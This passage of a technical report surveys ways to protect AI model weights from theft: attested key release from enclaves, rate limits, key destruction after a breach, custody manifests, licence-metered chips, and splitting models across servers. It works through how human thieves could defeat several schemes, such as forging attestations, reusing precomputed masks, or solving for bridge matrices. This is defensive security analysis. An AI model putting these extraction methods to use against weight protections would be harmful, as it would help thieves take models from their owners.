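If the owner connects the key server for half an hour every twelve hours, it is reachable about 4% of the time. This delays an attacker by at most half a day, since they can wait for the next session. The larger benefit is probably that staff can watch the server while it is connected and compare each request with the enclave starts they planned. An enclave that crashes between sessions has to wait for the next one unless somebody makes an extra connection. That is tolerable for a research model but awkward for a service with millions of users.

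The connection can also be automatic, but the owner must then decide what triggers it. If any key request can trigger it, the attacker can bring the server online too. Controlled availability also works better on the developer's own machine than with a cloud key service, where an attacker with the administrator's account could re-enable a key the owner had disabled.

### Where a rate limit would fit

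The reference design doesn't limit key releases. The natural place for a limit is step 5, after the server accepts the attestation and before it unwraps the data key. There, the limit would count only the times an approved enclave receives the key, which is roughly the number of starts. An outsider couldn't use up the allowance by sending requests that fail the check.

Suppose the owner runs 200 enclaves and each restarts every 20 days on average. They need ten releases a day, and the owner might set the cap at 15 to allow for a bad day. Whether the cap does anything depends on what the thief can do:

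- A thief who has a credential but no approved enclave gets no keys at all, whatever the cap.
- A thief who can extract the data key from an enclave needs one release, so a cap of 15 is no obstacle.
- A thief who can start the owner's loader in an enclave of their own can use the model without being able to read its weights. The cap limits how many copies they can start.

A thief may be able to rent a machine of the right type from the same cloud and run the loader, which isn't secret. Attestation identifies the hardware and the program, but not necessarily the person paying for the machine. If the access policy checks nothing else, the server will send the key to the thief's enclave, which decrypts the stolen weights and answers the thief's prompts. The owner uses ten of the 15 daily releases, so the thief can then start five copies a day.

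The obvious remedy is for the policy to also check which machine or account is requesting the key. The owner could also write the loader so that it erases the data key and the weights after 24 hours unless the server approves it again. The 200 enclaves would then need about 200 approvals a day, plus those for unplanned restarts, and the cap would limit how many copies can keep running. If the server stopped approving a thief's copy, the thief would lose the model within a day. This works only while the enclave is secure, because the thief's copy has to erase itself.

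Anthropic has raised the possibility of checking each use. The loader could refuse to run a prompt without a signature from a safety classifier, a separate model that screens for dangerous requests. Capping the number of signatures would then limit the number of prompts. But the weights would already be decrypted inside the enclave when this check runs, and only the loader's code would enforce it, so a thief who got the weights out could run them without signatures.

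### Changing keys after a theft

Suppose the owner learns that somebody copied the encrypted weights from a storage bucket last week. The wrapped data key was stored next to them, so the thief probably has it too.

Replacing the wrapping key, or re-encrypting the owner's files under a new data key, doesn't alter the stolen copy. If the server keeps the old wrapping key to open old backups, it can still unwrap the thief's copy of the data key for anybody who satisfies the policy.

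To make last week's file useless, the owner has to destroy every copy of the old data key it controls, including those in the memory of running enclaves, in backups and on the key server. The owner can't delete the thief's wrapped copy, so it also has to destroy the old wrapping key. The thief is then left with encrypted weights and an encrypted key that nobody can decrypt without breaking the encryption.

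Destroying the old key too early would risk losing the model, so the owner first needs a copy of the weights encrypted under a new data key. This copy is made inside an enclave so that the plaintext doesn't spread. The machines can then restart from it in turn, while the server refuses all further requests for the old key. Once the last machine has moved over, the owner can destroy the old key.

A wrapping key that protects ten models is hard to destroy, because the other nine may still depend on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies of a model, since anyone who compromises it can decrypt them all. Separate keys also make it easier to respond to a theft. If each data centre's copy is encrypted under its own keys, a theft from one site requires new keys only at that site.

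Another of their reasons is that ciphers limit how much data one key can safely encrypt, and weights are unusually large. AES-GCM, a widely used method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in a single operation. A 500-gigabyte model therefore needs at least eight operations, each with its own starting value, because reusing one under the same key can reveal information about the weights.

Destroying a key is final only if no recovery system can restore it. At SL5, RAND asks for keys with no alternative means of access, so that losing the key means losing the data. Most companies instead keep spare keys, because an administrator's mistake could otherwise destroy a model that cost over $100 million to train. The old data key may survive in any of these spares.

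The attested exchange can also leave an encrypted copy of the data key outside the owner's control. The server sends the data key encrypted to the enclave's public key, and an attacker on the host could have recorded that message. The recording would still exist after the owner destroyed their keys. If the public-key encryption is ever broken, the thief can recover the data key and decrypt the stolen weights, even if the cipher used on the weights remains secure.

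None of this helps against a thief who already has the old data key or the plaintext weights. Plaintext copies may survive from training, which usually happens outside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying these copies once the encrypted version is ready. If the theft involved a flaw in the loader, the owner must also remove the flawed version's measurement from the access policy, or an attacker could start that version again.

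### What RAND asks for at SL4

RAND's study includes enclaves in its benchmark for SL4. It added the words "when available", because in mid-2024 enclaves on GPUs were not ready for production. The experts it interviewed disagreed about much of what SL4 requires, but they overwhelmingly supported this measure. RAND sets three conditions:

- The enclave must protect against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the enclave and stay there.
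- The enclave must run only signed code that auditors have examined, and that code may output nothing except the model's responses.

No GPU enclave met the first condition in 2024. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips still depend on an enclave in the main processor for part of their protection, and makers of commercial enclaves generally don't promise to stop physical attacks. Attackers with access to the data centre therefore remain a threat, and state agencies are the most likely to get someone inside.

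Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the second condition as effectively requiring the third placement, with the key server inside the enclave. If the key may never leave the enclave, an outside server has no releases to count or limit. A developer with many machines would still have to move the key from one enclave to another, and a limit could count those transfers. But the enclave's own code would have to enforce that limit, so an attacker who broke the enclave would get past both protections at once. A separate server can still refuse requests after one enclave has failed.

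The two documents are not independent endorsements of enclaves. Irregular notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored the RAND study.

At SL5, RAND describes a device like a hardware security module that would hold the weights themselves. It would let people run or fine-tune the model, but its hardware would prevent the weights from leaving. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

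### What is in use in late 2026

By June 2025, Amazon (Nitro Enclaves), Google (Confidential Space) and Microsoft (Confidential VMs) all offered enclaves in their clouds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic pointed to two working examples of AI models in enclaves, one on Amazon's system and one on Nvidia's H100, but both were examples of protecting users' prompts and answers rather than protecting weights from theft.

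Government guidance also tends to be about protecting data. NIST, the US standards institute, took comments until July 2026 on a draft, IR 8320E, that describes an example blueprint for using confidential computing in the cloud to keep datasets safe while AI programs work on them.

Anthropic has published more about its plans for protecting weights than about any finished system. In 2025 it called the work on confidential inference "still early". In February 2026 it listed several candidates for ambitious security projects, including a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model research and development. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company had chosen two other projects by April: a small-scale trial of research under extreme security, and a way to verify that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

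The trial produced a prototype. An October 19, 2026, update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a plan to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The company had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. The update discusses isolation in connection with air-gapped operations, which use networks with no outside connection. Isolation is a different protection from attested key release, because a key server on an isolated network can still release keys to any program with the right credential.

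Neither of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports includes enclaves or attested key release among its ten notable controls for weight security. Both lists are partly redacted, so Anthropic may still have such a system. The closest listed control rejects privileged operations from outside approved network locations, which Anthropic says is meant to make stolen tokens useless from an attacker's own machines. Attestation would also stop an intruder who used a stolen token from an approved location but couldn't run the approved program.

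In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centres of its own and running more software directly on the hardware. It will then be responsible for some of the protection that the 2025 design left to its compute providers.

Demand for privacy may bring enclaves into wide use before demand for weight security does. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave-based services by mid-2027. The services would hide customers' prompts from the AI company, and the same enclaves could hold the only decrypted copies of the weights.

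## Encrypted weights on customers' own machines

A hospital or bank that can't send its records to an outside AI service may ask the developer to deliver the model instead. The customer then holds the encrypted weights and owns the machines that run them, so it doesn't need to steal the file. The developer worries that the customer, or somebody who breaks into the customer's network, will decrypt the weights and keep a working copy after the contract ends.

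### One key for 707 tensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a common file format for publishing models. A Safetensors file begins with a readable header that lists the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers, mostly matrices, that make up the weights) and gives their positions in the file. Software can read the header and then fetch only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would hide the header and prevent this, so CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor under its own random data key.

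The header also gains four additions: the tensors' data keys, wrapped by a master key; the address where software can get the master key; a set of access rules; and a digital signature over the whole header. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors, these take up only 178 kilobytes. Loading the model goes as follows:

1. The loader on the customer's machine reads the header, fetches the public key for the signature and checks that nobody has altered the header.
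2. It checks the machine against the local part of the access rules, which may ask for a particular device or an attestation.
3. It sends the header and the evidence about the machine to the key server.
4. The server checks the signature again and applies the remote part of the rules.
5. If the machine passes, the server sends back the master key.
6. The loader unwraps a tensor's data key and decrypts the tensor when the program first uses it, then keeps the plaintext in memory.

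The master key is a wrapping key, but unlike those in the earlier designs, it leaves the key server. One release therefore opens all 707 tensors, and a customer who saves the master key can reopen the file at any time. CryptoTensors has no cap on key releases, and adding one would achieve little.

Even if each customer has a different master key, one customer's unwrapped keys would open every customer's copy. Changing the master key changes the wrapped keys in the header, but the tensors stay encrypted under the same 707 data keys. To keep the copies separate, the owner has to encrypt the weights under different data keys for each customer.

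Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, encrypted files took roughly 6 to 20 times as long to load as ordinary ones. The largest model's loading time rose from 7.6 seconds to 112. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, encrypted files took two to six times as long. Encryption made almost no difference to speed once a model had loaded. The largest produced about 43 tokens a second in vLLM with or without it.

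Most of the delay comes from handling the data, not from cryptography. Loading one tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055 and copying and repackaging took nearly all the rest. Better engineering could probably remove much of that extra work. Even now, an extra two minutes matters little for a service that restarts once a week.

### A trusted server and an untrusted customer

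Zhu and colleagues assume an adversary who has the complete file but not the keys. They also assume a key server that everyone can trust, and they treat protecting that server and distributing keys as outside the paper's scope. These assumptions fit a stranger who downloads the file from a public website, but not a paying customer, whose machine receives the master key.

CryptoTensors needs only software, so the customer can run the loader on an ordinary computer and, as its administrator, read the master key or the plaintext weights from memory. The customer can also edit the loader to skip the local rules. The remote rules are harder to avoid and can require an enclave, but in that case the enclave keeps the weights from the customer, and the file format only carries the rule that requires it.

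Storing access rules in the file also means that the key server must be configured in advance with whose signature to accept. Otherwise a customer could write lenient rules, sign them with their own key and point the header to that key.

The key server may also be in the customer's building. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a guide to running proprietary models on machines that somebody else operates, describes an on-premises key server that holds the model owner's keys and release policy. Machines there can get keys without an internet connection. But CryptoTensors assumes that the key server is trustworthy, and here the possible thief controls the building it is in. The owner may need the customer's cooperation to read the server's log or stop it from releasing keys.

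### What a custody manifest contains

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is meant to restrict the customer directly. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, released it in September 2026 as a preliminary open specification, with a Python toolkit and a set of tests. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, as saying "WCM protects the model from the customer".

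In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a manifest, a signed document that accompanies the encrypted weights. The manifest identifies the exact weights, lists the measurements of the serving programs that may load them, and states what evidence the hardware must supply, which can include an attestation from the GPU as well as the main processor. It can also link to a separate signature that shows who published the model.

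The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key server, both sign the policy. The server also records which manifest it has approved, so a customer can't substitute one with weaker rules. Even a routine software update needs new approval before the updated program can get a key.

The key server releases the key through an attested exchange like the one in the data-centre design, and the permission to use the key expires. The program in the enclave must renew this permission within a set interval or stop answering prompts and wipe the key. The owner can withdraw a customer's access by having the server refuse the next renewal, but the customer can still use the model until the current permission expires.

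Siddique's article and Pogorelec's report describe limits on which machines may hold the key and for how long, but neither describes a cap on use. A customer with one approved machine could therefore sell the model's answers to a thousand other people, much as pay-television pirates shared the output of one card. The custodian could count key releases and renewals, because both go through its server, but it doesn't see individual prompts. The builder would need to put a counter in the serving program to cap prompts.

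### Tests without the chips

OPAQUE's public demonstration runs in a single ordinary Python process, without an enclave. The process acts as both the key server and the customer's machine, using synthetic attestations and a placeholder for the key. Siddique ran it with an approved measurement and got the key, then changed the measurement and got a refusal. This shows that the program applies the rule correctly to the evidence it receives, but not that a real customer would be unable to forge the evidence or read the key.

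The test suite has the same limit. All 91 checks passed, but they used synthetic certificates and skipped cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Those runs would be better evidence, but a builder would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

OPAQUE also acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation article that an approved program may still be able to export the weights, and that when the Python toolkit marks a key as expired, this doesn't prove that the machine has erased the key from memory.

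The most serious weakness is that a customer who extracts the hardware's signing key from a chip can sign false attestations, which the key server can't distinguish from real ones. Physical attacks on enclaves are a greater danger here than in a cloud data centre, because the customer can keep the machine on a workbench for months.

### How long a permission should last

Like the 24-hour approvals suggested for the data-centre loader, expiry has no effect on somebody who has already extracted the key.

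For a customer who hasn't managed that, the length of the permission determines how long an outage the service can survive. For example, suppose a permission lasts three days and the machine renews it once a day. If the connection fails just before a renewal, the permission still has two days left, so the service survives any outage of up to two days.

Suppose somebody steals the whole machine just after a renewal. The owner notices at once and refuses further renewals, but the thief has unplugged the network cable and can use the model for another three days. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a second, that is about 259 million tokens. If the owner takes a week to notice and the thief can keep renewing in the meantime, the thief can use the model for up to ten days.

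The same calculation for other periods, also illustrative, shows what the owner gives up to let the customer work offline:

| Permission lasts | Machine renews every | Outage the service always survives | Longest use after withdrawal | Tokens in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 hour | 3.6 million |
| 3 days | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 259 million |
| 30 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days | 2.6 billion |

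If a permission lasts for a time L and the machine renews it at intervals of r, the service always survives an outage of up to L − r, and a thief can keep using the model for at most L after the owner withdraws access. Renewing more often brings the two figures closer together. But L can never be shorter than the outage the customer needs to survive, because the key server can't distinguish a disconnected thief from a disconnected customer. An hour might be enough for a bank with two internet connections, but not for a ship that spends weeks at sea.

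A long permission also doesn't help a machine that loses power while offline. If the enclave keeps the key only in working memory, the power loss erases it, and the machine has to contact the server before it can start the model again. To restart without the server, the machine needs a key in permanent storage.

Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues built a system of this kind for small devices (*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, 2026). Before delivery, the model's distributor burns a secret into the device's fuses, tiny components that can be written only once and that only the enclave can read. The enclave derives the model's key from this secret. The researchers rejected remote attestation because some devices start up without an internet connection. In their tests, answers from unmodified models took 6% longer.

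In the table's terms, this permission never expires, so a thief who takes the device can use the model for as long as the hardware works, and the distributor can't withdraw access. The thief still can't copy the weights to other machines without breaking the enclave. Vandenberghe and colleagues leave invasive physical attacks out of scope, although a thief who has the device has ample opportunity to try them.

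Expiry by date also requires a clock that the customer can't turn back. If the enclave takes the time from the host machine, a dishonest customer can hold the clock at a date before expiry. Siddique leaves it to whoever deploys the system to provide a suitable source of time.

### Counting work on the chip

A device can limit use without a clock by counting its work. The model's owner allows a fixed amount, a counter goes down as the chip runs, and the chip stops when the counter reaches zero. The device needs no network connection until then. The counter has to be in hardware that the customer can't reset, because restoring an old backup could erase software's record of recent use.

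Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out such a scheme for AI chips, called offline licensing, but for a different purpose. It would let a government disable smuggled chips or chips used to train dangerous models. A think-tank report, CNAS (2024), had proposed a similar operating licence, which chipmakers could initially deliver by updating the chips' firmware (their built-in software).

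A licence in Petrie's design is a small file that a regulator has digitally signed. It contains a licence number, the identity of one chip and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, or about 7.7 days on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

When the chip starts, it checks the signature and confirms that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any it has used before. It permanently records the new number, adds the allowance to its meter and begins to work. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. The owner of a chip with no network connection can request licences by email and carry the files over by hand.

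The permanent record prevents a customer from reusing a licence, as long as the customer can't rewrite the record. Ordinary flash memory isn't good enough, because a customer could save its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards. Petrie suggests fuses, which can't be restored once blown, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare.

This shortage brings back the problem of long permissions. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, uses one per licence and must last five years, each licence must cover at least 18 days on average. A restart also wastes the rest of the current licence, so a chip that restarts often would need even larger allowances or more fuses.

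Customers could also stockpile licences and keep working after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after the chip attests that it has used its old ones, but a customer with a month's supply can still run for a month.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the meter into the chip's circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each with its own allowance and control over an operation the chip needs. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

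These blocks each generate a random number and accept only a licence signed for that number, so they can reject old licences without keeping a permanent record of them. Their allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a power cut during a network outage stops the chip until somebody brings new licences. Petrie suggests licences that last for days to give operators time to restore a lost connection, accepting that a stolen chip may also work for days.

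### A quota that stays with the chip

This kind of quota limits the cycles a chip can use, whether or not it is running stolen weights. A thief who has the plaintext weights can copy them to other suitable chips, where the quota has no effect unless those chips also have meters.

The quota could protect weights if the owner combined it with attested key release. The key server would release the data key only to enclaves on metered chips, and the owner would need to control the licences, which a regulator controls in Petrie's scheme. A thief who stole a customer's server could then run the model only until the allowances ran out, unless they could extract the weights or defeat the meters. If every chip had a fresh licence of 10^15 cycles, the allowances would last for 7.7 days of continuous use.

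Even then, the owner would be limiting the amount of computation, not the number of answers. A thief who could choose shorter prompts or process more of them at once would get more answers from the same number of cycles. Petrie mentions, as future work, licences that permit only specific model weights. These would let an owner set a separate quota for each model, but they would still restrict only chips that have the security blocks.

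## Splitting a model so that no thief holds all of it

An owner can depend less on the customer's hardware by never handing over a complete model. Either the owner keeps one part on a server they control, or several parties each hold a part, and the parts must work together to produce every token. No master key would let a thief run the model without the server, so a rate limit there limits how much the model can be used. But this is useful only if a thief can't rebuild the missing part and the extra communication leaves the model fast enough to use.

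### A small part worth keeping

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits a language model between a trusted server and a cheaper device that a thief may control completely. Each layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers, called activations, by a matrix of weights. A standard method, singular value decomposition, rewrites such a matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called components, and gives each a strength. In large language models the strengths fall off quickly, so a few components account for much of the matrix's effect.

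SLIP keeps the strongest components of selected matrices on the server and puts everything else on the device. Here is a two-by-two example, with semicolons separating the rows:

[6 4; 4 6] = [5 5; 5 5] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The two components have strengths of 10 and 2. The server keeps the first, and the device gets the second.

In a real model, the server's share is small. If the server keeps 50 components of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it can store them as about 410,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix.

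Refael and colleagues measured how removing these components affected perplexity in three models, LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. Perplexity measures the uncertainty of a model's predictions, expressed roughly as a number of equally likely words, so lower is better. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten components from a single block of the model raised perplexity from about 10 to the thousands. The device's part is therefore useless as it stands, though a thief might still be able to repair it.

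### A masked exchange for each layer

The server could simply send each layer's activations to the device and add its own share to the reply. But the device would then see what goes into and comes out of each layer, and after enough prompts a thief could solve for the hidden weights as a set of linear equations. SLIP prevents this with random masks. Call the server's part of the matrix C and the device's part D:

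1. In advance, the server picks a random list of numbers r and computes D × r.
2. When the real activations a arrive, it sends the device a + r.
3. The device returns D × (a + r).
4. The server subtracts D × r, which leaves D × a. It adds its own C × a and applies the layer's nonlinear function.

Suppose a is (2, 1), r is (57, 90), and both sides keep only remainders after division by 101. The server sends (59, 91). The device multiplies this by its matrix and gets (−32, 32), which it returns as (69, 32). The server has already computed D × r as (68, 33). It subtracts that to get (1, −1), then adds its own share of (15, 15) to get (16, 14), the same result as multiplying a by the full matrix.

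As with Pythia's blinded passwords, the message reveals nothing to the device about the unmasked numbers. The masks cancel exactly, so the split model gives the same answers as the unsplit one, as long as the weights and activations are integers within the chosen range.

The server also knows the prompt, so besides counting tokens it could refuse some requests outright.

Preparing masks takes a lot of computation, however. To compute D × r, the server does the same multiplication that the split was meant to leave to the device, and it can use each mask only once. In Refael and colleagues' estimate, the server does just 1.5% as much arithmetic as running the whole model would take. The estimate splits 70 of the model's 224 matrices, so preparing fresh masks for those 70 would add about 31% of the whole model's arithmetic. The server can move this work to quiet hours but can't avoid it. It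 also has to keep the original matrices, so a thief who breaks into the server gets both parts of every split matrix.

One shortcut is to prepare a few masks in advance and mix them in new proportions each time. The SLIP cost estimate appears to be based on this shortcut, with 50 stored noise vectors. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke related systems that use it, and recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. They list SLIP in the same family but demonstrated their attacks on other systems.

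The weakness probably carries over. A thief can send the same prompt repeatedly, which keeps the activations the same while the masks change. Subtracting one message from another then cancels the activations and leaves a mixture of the stored vectors. After about 50 subtractions, the thief knows every direction the masks can take and can read the activations in the other 4,046 of 4,096 dimensions. Generating a fresh mask for each message, instead of mixing stored vectors, prevents this attack.

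### What the proofs cover

Refael and colleagues prove that a device that follows the rules learns nothing useful from the masked messages beyond what the model's answers reveal. The proof assumes a "safe" split, meaning that the device's part gives a thief no real help in rebuilding the model. They hypothesize that every large language model has such a split, but the safety of a split still has to be tested by experiment.

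A thief who controls the device may also send wrong replies on purpose. *SLIP-SEC*, a later companion paper (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), adds a check for this. The server picks a random list z in advance and computes z × D. When the device replies, the server multiplies z by the reply, and multiplies z × D by the message it sent. The two results should match if the reply is correct, and this check takes far less work than repeating the device's calculation.

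If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong reply passes one check with probability 1/p. With k checks in each of L layers, the chance that the server accepts a wrong answer is at most L/p^k. For 224 layers, two checks per layer and a prime near two billion, this bound is less than one in 10^16. Jain and colleagues leave it to whoever builds the system to defend against attacks that exploit timing, poor random numbers or network flaws.

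Their proof covers a network in which every layer is split. The 2024 design splits only some layers, and the server sends unmasked activations whenever the next layer is held entirely on the device. A thief with the device can therefore see the inputs and outputs of each run of split layers. If a split layer stood alone and its nonlinear function were reversible, about 4,096 tokens would give the thief enough equations to solve for its whole matrix. Any usable rate limit would allow that many tokens, which is only a few pages of text. The versions Refael and colleagues tested split whole blocks, which are harder to attack, but the thief still sees the inputs and outputs of a much shorter network than the full model.

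### Seventy round trips for one token

Refael and colleagues calculate that one pass through a split model takes 222 milliseconds. The device's arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds, data transfer takes 71 and the server's arithmetic takes less than 1. Their calculation is for a simplified version of Llama 2, with an assumed network delay of 35 milliseconds in each direction.

The transfer time looks far too low. It covers only one round trip, but the estimate splits 70 matrices, and each exchange has to wait for the layer before it. Seventy round trips of 71.3 milliseconds would take 5 seconds per token. Some matrices take the same input and could share a trip, which might reduce the total to four trips in each of the ten split blocks. Those 40 trips would take 2.9 seconds.

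The next table shows the speed of a single answer if the arithmetic takes 20 milliseconds per token, an assumed figure, and the rest of the time goes on waiting:

| Round-trip time | 1 exchange per token | 40 exchanges | 70 exchanges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 ms (same data centre) | 49 tokens/s | 25 tokens/s | 18 tokens/s |
| 10 ms (nearby city) | 33 tokens/s | 2.4 tokens/s | 1.4 tokens/s |
| 71.3 ms (SLIP's network) | 11 tokens/s | 0.35 tokens/s | 0.2 tokens/s |

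In the slowest case, a 500-token answer takes 42 minutes. The device can work on other people's answers while it waits, but this doesn't make any single answer faster. Processing a prompt is quicker because all its tokens can travel together.

The distance between the machines matters most, because a model split across the internet is too slow for conversation, while one split between two machines in the same building loses perhaps half its speed. The method therefore suits an owner protecting its own data centre better than one who ships models to customers. A thief who copied the files from the main machines would lack the part held on the server, and the server could detect and refuse requests from anywhere else.

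The trusted part can also sit in an enclave on the same machine. *SecureInfer* (2025) reports that each transfer from the graphics processor to the main processor takes 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds, and that the model runs at 8.44 tokens a second, about half its unprotected speed. But a thief who takes the machine gets both parts and doesn't need the owner's remote server, so any limit on use depends on the enclave.

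### Rebuilding the server's part

The small example above is easy to break. The device's matrix, [1 −1; −1 1], works only along the direction (1, −1). Components are always at right angles, so the missing one must lie along (1, 1), and the thief lacks only its strength. Refael and colleagues show that the same attack works on a matrix of any size if the server keeps just one component. They therefore require the server to keep at least two, and use 50 in their cost estimate.

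Even 50 may hide less than it seems to. If the device stores its matrix precisely enough, a thief can work out which 50 input directions and which 50 output directions the matrix leaves empty. The missing part maps one set to the other, so the thief has only 50 × 50 = 2,500 unknown numbers to find per matrix, or 175,000 for 70 matrices, compared with billions in the whole model. The owner could disguise the gap by adding random numbers there on the device and subtracting them on the server, since Jain and colleagues' protocol works for any two matrices that add up to the original.

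Refael and colleagues tested a more general attack on Phi-2. They removed the server's part and tried to restore the model by fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Before fine-tuning, all the exposed models performed no better than chance. After ten passes through the data, the versions that left 92% to 97.5% of the computation on the device had still not recovered. Other versions were easier to restore, so the result depends on where the owner splits the model.

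This is encouraging but weak evidence about a frontier model. Phi-2 is small, the training was cheap, and the attack did not use the geometry that narrows the search to 175,000 numbers. A thief who hoped to save $100 million in training costs could afford to try much harder. SLIP also does not defend against copying a model's abilities from its answers, a threat that Refael and colleagues explicitly leave out.

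### Pieces that go out of date

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a system without a trusted server. It is meant for a large group of strangers who pool their hardware to train a model and then share the income from running it. If any of them could leave with a full copy, customers would have little reason to keep paying the group.

The model runs as a chain of stages, each made up of a few consecutive layers on a different participant's machine, so nobody holds the whole model at once. But a thief could leave and rejoin under new names until they had held every stage. To stop a thief from combining stages collected this way, the participants keep changing the weights, for instance every 30 seconds, without changing the model's answers.

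Suppose that the first stage multiplies its input by a matrix V and the second multiplies the result by U. The participants pick a random matrix T that has an inverse, meaning a matrix T⁻¹ that undoes it. The first stage replaces V with VT, and the second replaces U with T⁻¹U. Together they still compute the same thing:

(VT)(T⁻¹U) = V(TT⁻¹)U = VU

Let V be [1 2; 0 1] and U be [1 0; 3 1]. For the input (1, 1), the first stage produces (1, 3) and the second turns this into (10, 3). Now let T be the quarter turn [0 1; −1 0]. The first stage's matrix becomes [−2 1; −1 0] and the second's becomes [−3 −1; 1 0]. For the same input, the first stage produces (−3, 1), but the second stage's output is still (10, 3).

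If a thief copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it, the two stages together give a different result. The old first stage produces (1, 3), which the new second stage turns into (0, −1).

Real stages also contain nonlinear functions, and the transform cancels before it reaches them. In transformers, the usual design for language models, some activations skip layers. This makes each stage depend on the transforms at both of its ends, so a thief needs copies of all the stages from almost the same moment.

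The participants discard each transform after using it. To connect Monday's first stage to Tuesday's second stage, the thief would need the product of all the transforms in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. But a participant learns the latest transform and could use it to connect stages from either side of that one change, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before they join.

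None of this helps if the thief copies every stage at the same time.

The chance of this depends heavily on the thief's share of the machines. Suppose there are ten stages with five copies of each, and the system assigns machines at random after every change. By Long and colleagues' formula, a thief with 1% of the machines has about a 0.3% chance of collecting a matching set in a million changes, which take just under a year at one every 30 seconds. A thief with 3% is almost certain to succeed in that time. Keeping each machine on the same stage, as they recommend, would make the thief's task harder, but the design still assumes that most participants are honest and don't pool their pieces.

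### Cheap to run, on one machine

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In 32-bit arithmetic, the perplexity changed by less than 0.01, but in 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. They fixed this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk, transforming that copy, and loading a rounded version each time.

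For Llama 3.2 1B, changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to the graphics processor's memory use. The group also trained three sizes of GPT-2 while changing the weights. The final losses (prediction errors) were within 0.01 of those from ordinary training, as long as the transforms only rotated or reflected the activations. Training took 1.6% longer.

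All these experiments simulated the participants on a single machine. On a real network, every token has to pass through the whole chain. With ten stages and 35 milliseconds between neighbours, that takes at least 350 milliseconds, so the model can't generate any one answer faster than three tokens a second.

The design has no cap on use, but one would be easy to add. Every token must pass through every stage, so anyone who controlled all the copies of one stage could count tokens and refuse to process more. This dependence also makes it hard to inspect the complete model or shut it down. Long and colleagues warn that the design could help people run harmful AI services out of reach of safety checks.

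### Making old pieces fit

Long and colleagues tested whether a thief could repair a mismatched set by training it further. They assembled a copy of Llama 3.2 1B in which each layer's weights came from a different moment. Its perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. Reaching 17 took roughly 80%.

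So the stolen pieces saved the thief 20% to 40% of the training compute, which is a good result for the defence. But the test retrained the stolen weights. A thief could instead freeze them and search only for the bridge matrices, which have about 4 million numbers at each boundary, and that might take much less compute.

There is also a way to calculate a bridge matrix directly. If the same input passes through the model at both times, the activations at the boundary differ only by the bridge. Writing them as matrices X (earlier) and X′ (later), with B for the bridge:

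X′ = XB

A thief who has seen both can solve for B if the input contains enough independent tokens (at least 2,048 for Llama 3.2 1B). Long and colleagues accept that extraction would then take almost no effort. They consider the attack impractical because the same input is very unlikely to recur, and because other participants could detect a thief who injected false activations to force a match.

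That is reasonable for training on randomly assigned data, but it seems too optimistic for a public service, because the thief can also be a customer. They could send the same few thousand tokens whenever one of their machines held a new stage, and repeat the request until it passed through that machine. The activations would be genuine, so checking for unusual ones wouldn't help, and a rate limit wouldn't stop so few tokens. The service would have to recognise repeated prompts, or change the activations in a way that the next stage could undo but the thief could not.

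### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows a machine to calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. A toy version hides each number as a power of 2, so that 3 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 16. Multiplying 8 by 16 gives 128, which is 2^7, the hidden form of 3 + 4. Anyone can undo this toy version, but secure schemes use random noise and far larger objects, and they can both add and multiply the hidden numbers.

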